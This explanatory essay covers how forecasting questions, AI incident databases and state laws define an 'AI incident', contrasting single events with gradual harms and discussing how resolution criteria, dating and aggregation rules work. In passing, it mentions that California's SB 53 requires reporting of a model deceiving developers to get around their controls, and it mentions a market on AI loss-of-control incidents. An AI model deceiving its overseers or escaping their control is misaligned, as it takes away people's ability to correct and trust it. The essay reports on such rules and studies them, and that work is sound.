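# What counts as an "AI incident" in a forecast: single events, gradual harms and how questions are resolved

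## What forecasters and record-keepers need an "AI incident" to be

An AI incident is, roughly, an event or bounded episode in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. Forecasters and record-keepers need a more exact definition. Forecasters estimate the probability of future harm from AI, and they have to write down beforehand what would prove them right or wrong. Record-keepers maintain databases of past harm, so they have to decide where one entry stops and the next starts. Neither group has an agreed definition to work from. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still listed the question of when a single incident begins and ends as an open problem.

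### A crash and a hiring gap

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25-mph zone and braked before hitting her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose investigators had video from a school camera and from the car. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has its own record of the crash and adds that the car had no safety operator on board.

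The other case comes from payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more young people losing or leaving jobs.

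The crash has a date, a street, a victim and a size. The cameras show which car hit whom, but the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published in March. The hiring gap opened over more than three years, so it has no single date, and its location can't be narrowed below a labour market. Nobody can list its victims, because a graduate whose application fails cannot tell whether the job would have existed without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and leave open how much of it AI caused. Its size depends on how it is measured. Employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% from November 2022 while employment in the comparison group grew by about 10%, and the 19% figure is the gap between them.

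The crash is a single event, a harm with an identifiable time, place and cause. The hiring gap, if AI is behind it, is a gradual harm, which builds up over months or years with no single moment when it happens. It is also an aggregate harm, visible only in totals across many people. Gradual harms are often aggregate, but an aggregate harm can also be sudden. For example, if a bank's lending model one night started rejecting slightly more applicants than it should, the change would show up only in the totals.

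### How a forecasting question works

Metaculus is a website that collects and scores predictions from thousands of people. Its questions typically take the form "Will X happen by Y?" One of them, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, resolves yes if the event causes at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars. Such a threshold needs an aggregation rule, which determines which separate harms count as one event. Without one, nobody can tell whether a hundred fatal crashes in a hundred towns, all caused by the same faulty software, would meet the threshold.

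Rules like these belong in the resolution criteria, the written rules that say which outcome has occurred. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the criteria differently, they are forecasting different things, and one will probably score badly through no fault of their own. The combined forecast is also less informative, because it mixes answers to two questions. Once the facts are known, a resolver, which can be a person, a panel or a named source, applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a public question, although the criteria for some important ones assign the decision to a designated individual or group.

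Then comes the score. For a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score that Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes works out as

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% earns 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would earn 100. Someone who says 80% gets +68 if the answer turns out to be yes and −132 if it turns out to be no. The rule is "proper", which means that honesty pays best on average. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points. One who believes 80% but says 90%, hoping to look bold, can expect fewer than 22.

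These scores all depend on p, which has no value until somebody establishes what happened. If nobody can, the 80% forecast receives neither +68 nor −132. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is too uncertain, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question made no provision for them. It doesn't score either kind, and its competition rules also exclude them from the tournament scores that decide the prize money. Prediction markets, where people trade shares in an outcome for real or play money, also can't pay the winners until someone establishes the outcome.

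A badly designed question can also resolve and still mislead. Metaculus warns that a question is tipped towards no if it sets a heavy burden of proof or if showing that the event occurred takes a great deal of research. This matters a good deal for slow harms. Suppose a question asks whether AI will have kept 100,000 graduates from getting a first job by 2030, and the criteria demand proof in each case. It will almost certainly resolve no, even if that many graduates have missed out because of AI.

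Questions about slow changes can still be answerable. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers one about the country's score in a named report on freedom. It also ran a question on average weekly jobless claims in July 2021, which resolved at 395,000 because the source published that figure. A regularly published statistic like this is an indicator when forecasters use it to track a gradual harm. They predict its value, and no one has to identify a particular incident behind it.

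### What an incident database is for

Unlike forecasters, record-keepers start with harm that someone has already reported. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the best-known public collections, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the database aims to make similar incidents less likely. Aviation partly inspired the database. Its *Defining an "AI Incident"* argues that airlines owe much of their safety to shared records of what went wrong, and reports that fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

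News stories are poor material for this until someone has sorted them. In 2024 the AIID held more than 3,000 reports on a little over 750 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Sean McGregor, who heads the non-profit behind the database, put the number of reports at 6,173 by May 2026 in his talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Counting reports would measure press interest, so the editors treat a report as evidence and write their own short account of the event it describes.

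*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that account to have a title that states the harm, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The title lets a later reader find the event and distinguish it from similar ones, and the date places it in a series. The standard fields let a researcher compare one chatbot case with another, or mark a new case as a variant, the guide's word for a distinct incident that involves the same system as one already on file and has similar causes and harms. Editors also apply a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. An editor would have trouble with nearly every field for the hiring gap.

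Researchers who pool several databases depend on the unit even more. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges records into 1,901 incidents, each a single harmful event or continuous episode that includes any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. It keeps records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. Mengesha, Owen, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, note that filters meant to catch incidents also let through composite narratives and stories about a general pattern. Those stories may be true, but nobody can add them to a count. Without a count, nobody can calculate a rate, which is needed to show, as in McGregor's example, that driverless cars are getting safer per mile even as they spread.

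Recording incidents can serve purposes other than prevention. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from accountability, and observe that few reporting systems achieve both, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. A regulator looking for someone to hold responsible may well want to define an incident more narrowly than an engineer looking for patterns would.

### Why "incident"

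At a May 2026 workshop on AI incident management held by NIST, the US standards institute, McGregor explained why the database, which began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", calls its entries "incidents". He said "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have left out intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" were, in his phrase, "not event-y", and "catastrophes", "misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific.

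The objection to "malfunction" also matters to forecasters. An early draft of the Metaculus question, in the forum post *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, referred to an event "precipitated by AI", but the published title uses "AI malfunction". On its face, the change excludes a crime in which the AI tools worked as the criminal intended, however many people died.

In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out at once and an accident if it burns them. AI record-keepers adopted the word "incident" to cover both. At the end of the talk, McGregor advised specifying whether one means a security, safety or misuse incident.

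### Sudden or gradual, actual or potential

"Not event-y" can mean that nothing happened at a particular time or that nobody was harmed. Both objections apply to a hazard such as a known flaw in a widely used system, which can exist for years without causing any event and has so far hurt nobody. They should be kept separate because a near miss happens at a particular time but harms nobody, while the hiring gap may harm people without any single event to date it by.

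Existing definitions disagree on these points, as a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues shows. AIAAIC, another public repository, requires an incident to be "sudden" but accepts one that only potentially causes harm. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, requires an incident to actually lead to harm but allows it to be an "event, circumstance or series of events", which leaves room for something slow. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classes something that only "could plausibly lead to" harm as a hazard. The AIID's nearest term to "hazard" is "issue", which covers harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected.

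In one case from Atherton and McGregor's guide, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The AIID classes this as a near-harm event, which makes it an incident. Wei and Heim would also call it an incident, since they count near misses. Under the OECD's wording it is a hazard, because no one got hurt. The difference can matter legally. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, whereas California's SB 53 also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one has been harmed.

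### Four places to draw the line

On slow harm, forecasters and record-keepers can take one of four positions.

- Only a single event should count, as in the Metaculus question on AI malfunction.
- A bounded episode can count as one incident too, which is how the AIID's editors come to write of a "specific event or traceable episode".
- Slow and cumulative harm belongs inside the definition, for which the OECD's "circumstance or series of events" leaves room.
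- Slow harm matters but is better forecast as a trend in an indicator, such as the employment figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update every month.

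## The view that only a single event should count

The Metaculus question on AI malfunction began as a draft that its author posted on an online forum in August 2021. The author wanted to know what kind of AI disaster might make people take seriously the problem of alignment, which is getting AI systems to do what people intend. The author hoped to identify warning signs that the wider public would notice. That aim favours sudden events, since people can easily miss a harm that develops over ten years.

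One reply to the draft brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software widely blamed for more than 100 deaths, and asked how much AI a similar system would need to contain for such a tragedy to count. The author called this a great point and had no firm answer. Another reply raised a slower harm. AI systems might manipulate people by making them addicted, as automated social media feeds arguably do already, so perhaps the question could track how much time people spend on their devices. The author thought that was a different question. Screen time can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and people disagree about whether more of it is bad.

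The published question kept the event and both thresholds but narrowed the cause to a malfunction. This rules out disasters that somebody ordered and those that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. A companion question on Metaculus with the same deadline requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, which is ten times the first question's death threshold and two hundred times its damage threshold.

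In 2025 the median forecast was 75% on the first question, from 135 forecasters, and 25% on the companion, from 36. Any event that meets the companion's higher thresholds also meets the first question's lower ones, so the difference between the medians implies a 50% chance that the worst AI malfunction before 2032 will be large enough for the first question but too small for the companion. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups of forecasters were not the same. The mean forecast on the first question was 64%, well below the median, so some forecasters must have thought the event much less likely than most did.

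### Why a single event is easier to settle

Most forecasting questions have a deadline, which works best for an event with a clear date. To decide whether AI had kept 100,000 graduates out of work by the end of 2031, a resolver would have to choose a dataset, a comparison group and a starting month, and any of those choices could change the answer.

Single events also produce evidence without anyone having to commission a study. When 100 people die at once, journalists report it, and police, coroners or accident investigators usually look into it. This is especially useful for resolving a question as "no", because a resolver who finds no report of an AI failure that killed 100 people can be fairly confident that there wasn't one. A lack of reports is weak evidence against a slow harm, because it may only mean that nobody has looked at the right statistics.

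Working out what would have happened without the AI system is also easier for a single event. A crash investigator has to reconstruct a few seconds on one street, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues, studying the hiring gap, had to estimate how employment would have developed across whole occupations.

Another argument for counting only single events is that cumulative totals grow as AI is used more. One question on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mainly with play money, is about whether an AI system will be blamed for at least 1,000 deaths before 2036. In December 2025 its creator decided that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could add up towards the total, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year and the driverless cars replacing them kill 2,000. The cars would save 8,000 lives a year and still reach the threshold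 in six months. Wider use also makes single disasters more likely, but each disaster at least involves a specific failure that someone can investigate.

### What the expert panel forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question concerned the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

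Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these figures by each group's overall probability of the event gives the experts a forecast of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, and the superforecasters about 35% and 18%.

These numbers don't fit well with the ones from Metaculus. Its 75% for an event before 2032 is far higher than 16% or 18% by 2031, but part of that gap could come from the Metaculus question's money threshold, which is a hundred times lower. The companion question is more puzzling. It requires a malfunction and either twenty times as many deaths as the LEAP question or twice as much damage, so it should be less likely to resolve yes, yet its forecasters gave it 25%. That figure may be a poor one, since the question had only 36 forecasters and they made their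 forecasts the year before the LEAP survey. The conflict is visible only because both questions specify a size and a date, and two surveys about "serious harm from AI" could disagree just as much without anyone being able to tell.

LEAP's forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

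That ranking weakens the claim that single events are easy to settle. Transport accidents support the claim best, because investigators have wreckage, recordings and long practice, but forecasters thought them a less likely source. A power grid failure has a clear start, but its death toll may not be clear. If hospitals lose power and homes lose heating for several days, statisticians may have to estimate the deaths in aggregate, by comparing the total with the number expected in a normal week. For a military strike, the people who know whether an AI system selected the target may have good reasons not to disclose it. A question about a single event removes most of the uncertainty about when something happened, but it can leave a lot of uncertainty about its size and cause.

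The institute's summary of the results also leaves out the aggregation rule, so it doesn't settle whether 50 deaths in several hospitals would count together if the same faulty software caused them all.

### Manifold's ban on adding up

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is about a single event and explicitly excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents. The event must cause $1 billion of damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough without any other loss. Traders can bet on whether the event will happen by the end of each year from 2025 to 2030.

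The damage also has to result directly from the decisions, actions or output of a fairly advanced AI system. Damage caused by traditional software bugs or by simple models for tasks such as speech recognition doesn't qualify. The creator generally excludes stock market swings too. Events that would qualify include the crash of an aircraft piloted by AI, the collapse of a building designed by AI, and an AI-led cyberattack that takes down a service as widely used as Gmail.

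Another of the creator's examples, a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, fits the rule badly. Unless they all died together, these would be 100 deaths in different places, probably over weeks or months, after separate conversations. That looks very much like cumulative damage from multiple incidents. The creator presumably thought of it as one event because one chatbot did one kind of harm. Many people would agree, but the rule as written doesn't explain why these deaths count as one event when a hundred crashes caused by the same driving software might not.

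The creator and the traders also discussed the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. A trader suggested that the question might already have been answered if ChatGPT or a similar tool had written the bug. The creator hesitated to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted. They all took for granted that the outage was a single event and discussed only its cause. If a year has only borderline events, the creator plans to resolve that year as N/A.

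Prices on the question moved in a way that makes sense for a dated event. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 15% chance that it would happen by the end of that year. By 30 October, with only two months left, this had fallen to 8%. The forecast for the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25%, while the one for the end of 2030 stayed at 71%. Traders seem to have pushed back the expected date without becoming less confident that the event would happen. A few months without the event can inform forecasts in this way when the harm would have been hard to miss.

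Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* instead limits the event to harm that an AI system causes within a three-day period. Two deaths in that period count together if the same system caused both, so nobody has to decide whether they are otherwise connected. But the limit is arbitrary. A fault that kills 30 people a day would count as 90 deaths whether it ran for three days or a month, although in a month it would kill about 900.

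A newer market, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, has a lower threshold of $100 million and covers only 2026. Traders put the probability at 25% in May. The market requires a credible, documented incident with quantifiable damage, and it can be resolved using sources that include official incident databases. A record-keeper's decision to file something as one incident could therefore help determine how the market resolves.

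### "A single incident" in two state laws

Lawmakers in California and New York have also limited their definitions to single events. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires certain developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents.

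The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. In either case, the harm must arise from "a single incident". The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of model behaviour, such as expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

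New York's RAISE Act now has nearly identical wording. The amended text published by the New York State Senate has the same $1 billion figure, the same "more than fifty people" and the same phrase about a single incident. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, but the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

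Both states started with a higher threshold for deaths and serious injuries but the same $1 billion figure. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) reports that the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

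Researchers have since used the lower figure too. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a paper on a possible major AI-assisted terrorist attack. He and his co-authors defined such an attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some frontier AI laws use those thresholds. LEAP's figure of 50 counts only deaths, so an explosion that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would pass the legal threshold but not LEAP's.

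Limiting the definition to single incidents suits laws that put duties on individual companies. A developer can work through how its model might help someone release a pathogen, then estimate the damage and add safeguards. Estimating its share of a decline in graduate hiring would be much harder, because the decline also depends on competitors, thousands of employers and interest rates.

| Question or law | Threshold | Date | Main exclusions |
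|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion (2021 dollars) | Before 2032 | Disasters that people ordered or that human negligence caused |
| Metaculus, companion question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion (2021 dollars) | Before 2032 | Same as above |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Before the end of 2050 | None listed in the summary of results |
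| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | $1 billion, counting each death as $10 million | By the end of each year, 2025 to 2030 | Cumulative damage from multiple incidents; most stock market losses; traditional software bugs |
| Manifold, three-day period | Bands from under 100 deaths or $100 million to over 100,000 deaths or $100 billion | By 2027 | Harm outside the three days |
| Manifold, loss of control | Over $100 million | During 2026 | Damage that nobody can quantify or attribute directly to the AI system |
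| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | In force since 1 January 2026 | Harm that doesn't arise from a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |

### The harms that the rule leaves out

Critics can accept that single events are convenient and still object that the largest harms from AI may not be events. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores one way this could happen, in which AI leads to a series of harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power. These harms interact, so that they do more damage together than they would separately, and eventually they cause a catastrophe or amount to one. For instance, disinformation might make it harder for voters to resist a concentration of power, which could leave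 fewer independent sources to correct the disinformation. On this account, a society could be in very serious trouble without any single incident passing a threshold of 100 deaths.

Bales models what could happen rather than measuring it, but many experts share the underlying concern. Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that researchers asked the experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the period from 2025 to 2030. The five with the highest expected severity included the centralisation of power and the spread of false or misleading information. The other three were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Weapons and cyberattacks fit a single-event question most easily of the five.

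In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts also judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on current trajectories. That result supports the critics less than it seems to, because a catastrophe in the study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. Someone who expected a huge cyberattack and someone who expected democracy to decline slowly could give the same rating. The ranking shows that experts take slow harms seriously, but the 10% figure can't show how much of the danger comes from them.

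Record-keepers face the same limitation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database across 13 kinds of harm. According to its introduction, the scale doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement, because it rates incidents individually. Better data on each incident wouldn't solve this, because an aggregate harm can be enormous while every individual case looks negligible or never reaches the database.

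Defenders of the single-event rule can reply that a question doesn't have to measure everything. The Metaculus draft's author took roughly this position on screen time, suggesting that it might be worth forecasting separately. A question that covered both plane crashes and social media addiction would be harder to resolve, and a forecast of 75% on it would be harder to interpret. LEAP follows this approach, since the same wave had separate questions on cybercrime losses and democratic backsliding.

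In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute went further with a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard includes both the probability of a single global catastrophe and the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. One threshold for the cumulative harm is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasters can therefore keep a strict question about a single event and add up smaller events separately. But the total still includes only harm from incidents, so it could miss a gradual loss of trust in the news that involved no identifiable attack.

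The reply is convincing for a forecasting question, as long as someone asks the other questions too and readers don't mistake the answer to one for the whole risk. If the Metaculus question resolves no in 2032, that will be good news about AI malfunctions, but readers will learn almost nothing from it about graduate employment. The reply is less convincing for a legal definition. Anyone who thinks a forecasting question is too narrow can quickly write another, but the duties attached to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk won't cover a harm outside that definition until the legislature changes the law.

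## The view that a bounded episode can count as one incident

The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The harm was serious, and it is clear who caused it and who suffered it. But it built up through thousands of separate decisions over several years, so a rule that accepts only single events would probably exclude this case.

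The AI Incident Database lists the scandal as one incident. Its editors record episodes as well as events if they can trace what happened, to whom and in what setting. They developed this approach over several years, partly because they kept receiving reports that didn't fit their categories.

### Issues and variants

When the database opened to the public in November 2020, it had a single category. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents and had a backlog of reports that didn't qualify as incidents. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category, "issue", for these reports.

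In a blog post about the proposal, McGregor and colleagues called their definition of an incident "eventy" and gave examples of what it excluded. One news story described an AI "prosecutor" in China, but the harm they expected from it hadn't happened yet. Another warned that deepfakes put online relationships at risk, without giving a specific example. A third reported that small changes to street signs could fool machine learning algorithms, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

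A harder case involved at least nine reports about facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints run by Israeli security forces. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, so they had no event to record. They considered treating the system's existence as a continuous harm to privacy and to freedom from discrimination. But Palestinians might argue that the checkpoint's human operators would impose the same harms without the system, so AI wouldn't be the cause. The editors classed the reports as issues, which kept them in the database without deciding whether the system caused harm.

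The editors then imagined the opposite problem, in which every misidentification at the checkpoints came to light. Each new incident takes an editor's time and creates work for the people who investigate and classify it, so separate records would soon overwhelm them. Their solution was that editors could group each further misidentification under the first as a "variant", with its own number after a decimal point so that people could still cite it.

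The definition of a variant has since loosened slightly. In 2022 a variant had to share "the same causative factors" as the known incident. In Version 2 of the editorial guide, which Atherton and McGregor issued on 1 October 2026, the causes need only be substantially similar, but the system must still be the same. If nobody knows which system was involved, editors usually link the two records as related incidents instead.

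### The five-question test

Under Version 2, an editor deciding whether a report describes an incident asks five questions.

1. Is there a specific event? A traceable series of occurrences is acceptable, but a general risk, trend or criticism isn't.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model can remain unknown if the source establishes that some AI capability played a part.
3. Is the AI system causally implicated? Editors apply the but-for test here. If a company's AI project leaks employee data because of ordinary access controls, the case fails.
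4. Is there harm or credible near harm? Somebody or something must have suffered more than inconvenience, or nearly done so. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't meet this standard, but an outage that interrupts emergency care does.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential event.

The hiring gap among young workers fails the first question because it is a trend across a labour market, but a dispute about jobs at one company can pass. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoff process disproportionately selected employees on protected leave. That case has one employer, an identifiable group of workers and a date, 20 May 2026. The database can therefore cover some of AI's effects on employment, but only where a source identifies particular decisions.

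An editor can depart from these rules if applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. This flexibility is useful for an archive but would be a drawback in a forecast's resolution criteria, which should lead two careful readers to the same answer.

### Campaigns and the events inside them

Once a report qualifies, the editor must decide whether it belongs to an incident already on file. A report of a later lawsuit or fine usually does. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the obstruction and the investigation go into one record.

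Campaigns are harder to count because they contain many acts that could each be an incident. Under the guide's rule, a coordinated campaign can count as one incident when the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Editors usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or mechanisms, and when separate records would help people search the database.

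Editors can also create one record for a campaign and another for an event within it, if that event has, for example, a victim, date or consequence worth recording separately. The same news report can support both records, which editors then link as related incidents. The guide warns against creating a record for every post, image or transaction, since that would only multiply entries.

The AI Incident Database already had records on both scales before Version 2. Its *Storm-1516* page, about a Russian disinformation group, lists a record of a single fake video from April 2024, in which a synthetic voice played "Olesya", a supposed internet troll in Kyiv who claimed to be interfering in the US election on Joe Biden's behalf. It also lists one of an entire network, Pravda, which allegedly flooded the internet with Kremlin disinformation that AI models then absorbed.

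Overlapping records make a database easier to search but complicate counting. If a campaign and one of its videos each have a record, anyone who adds up the database's incidents will count the video's harm twice. A forecaster predicting the number of incidents next year would need a rule for counting overlapping records.

### Dating something that lasted for years

Each incident gets one principal date. For a crash, this is the day it happened. For an ongoing episode, editors use the date harm first occurred, such as the date of the earliest documented discriminatory decision. For a bounded series, they use the date of the earliest identifiable event, such as a campaign's first deployment.

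If the evidence doesn't establish any of these, the editor can use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, or failing that, the date of the first public report of harm. As a last resort, the editor can use the publication date of the source used to create the record. The guide warns that class actions often reveal harm that has been going on for some time, so the filing date shouldn't replace an earlier documented start.

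This gives a slow episode a place in a chronological list but doesn't show how long the episode lasted, because the standard fields don't include an end date. The dates also vary in what they represent. Atherton's roundup, which came out before Version 2, gives 13 July 2026 for a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager, which can hardly be when the harm began. A chart of incidents by year would therefore mix the start dates of some episodes with much later dates for others.

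### One incident or 26,000?

Kevin Paeth and four co-authors reviewed the database's incidents in 2024. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* uses the Dutch scandal as an example of unclear timing. They couldn't identify a clear start because they couldn't tell when the problematic parts of the algorithm entered the decision-making process. The end was also unclear, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens.

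The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* puts the whole scandal in one record, dated 1 September 2018. According to its description, the false accusations were partly due to an algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The attached news reports include one from Vice that gives a figure of 26,000 families wrongly accused since 2013, and one from Politico about a mother of three who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance.

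The record's date is therefore years later than the first accusations, but it falls in the year the scandal became public, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An editor following Version 2 would look for the earliest documented discriminatory decision. The 2012 letter wouldn't settle the date without evidence that the algorithm played a part in it.

Paeth and his co-authors also noted a tension between combining all the harm into one event and treating each family's experience as a separate incident, but they didn't choose between the two. There is a good case for separate incidents, because each family received its own accusation and suffered its own losses. But that would create 26,000 records, about 16 times as many as the whole database had by the end of July 2026, when its numbering had reached 1,618, so almost any statistic drawn from it would mostly describe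 one Dutch benefits system.

As a compromise, editors could group the families' cases as variants under Incident 101, since they appear to involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. A variant doesn't need outside news coverage, so a family could in principle submit its own case. The campaign rule suggests that editors could instead keep the main record and add one for any family whose case is independently documented and would be useful to find separately.

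One record is probably enough for preventing a repeat of the Dutch scandal, since the lesson about using nationality as a risk factor is the same for every family. But a count of incidents measures harm very poorly, because it gives the scandal the same weight as the Waymo crash in Santa Monica, in which one child had minor injuries.

Even when there is only one record, it isn't obvious what it should include. Amnesty International lists many other failings in the scandal, including harsh rules, ruthless recovery of benefits and the obstruction of investigations. Parents who had acted in good faith faced accusations after minor administrative errors, such as a missing signature. A 2024 version of Incident 101 also included two Wired articles about a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam, a separate system with a different operator. The current rules would exclude those articles because they concern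 a different underlying event.

Many near-identical harms are a problem outside the Netherlands too. Paeth and his co-authors found that reports of crashes involving the same model of car often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another, so investigators may group them together. One record in the database covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Chatbots make the numbers even larger, because when millions of people use one every month, even a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of them.

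### Harm to society without an identifiable victim

The review's other difficult category was aggregate harm, in which people may not know that they were affected, unlike the Dutch families. The review's example was a record about YouTube's recommendations after the 2020 US presidential election.

The evidence comes from Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*. In November and December 2020 they recruited more than 300 Americans with YouTube accounts and asked them how concerned they were about election fraud. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded YouTube's recommendations. They then opened a randomly assigned video and clicked on a recommendation according to a randomly assigned rule. Because participants couldn't choose freely what to watch, the researchers could separate the algorithm's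 influence from the viewers' choices.

YouTube recommended three times as many videos about election fraud to the participants most sceptical of the result as to the least sceptical. The difference was about 8 videos out of roughly 400 recommendations per person, which works out to about 12 videos (3%) for the most sceptical and 4 (1%) for the least.

The AI Incident Database dates *Incident 348* to 1 November 2020 and lists the harmed party as YouTube users sceptical of the election results. But Paeth and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear whether people who received the recommendations had suffered direct harm. They saw a considerable danger to society if polarised political discourse is itself a harm. The study can't settle this because it measured what YouTube recommended, and its published summary doesn't report that anyone came to believe a false claim as a result.

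The review stated in 2024 that the database indexes such cases as incidents, although they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Version 2 of the guide is stricter. If a source presents only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, without identifiable events, editors should treat it as an issue until someone can identify the underlying incidents. Atherton and McGregor worked on both texts, but the guide doesn't list or explain this change.

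Under both texts, society can be a victim. The guide accepts harm to a "social system", and its standard terms for harmed interests include "epistemic integrity", which covers people's ability to know things and reason from reliable information. But it requires the harm to have occurred through a bounded event or episode.

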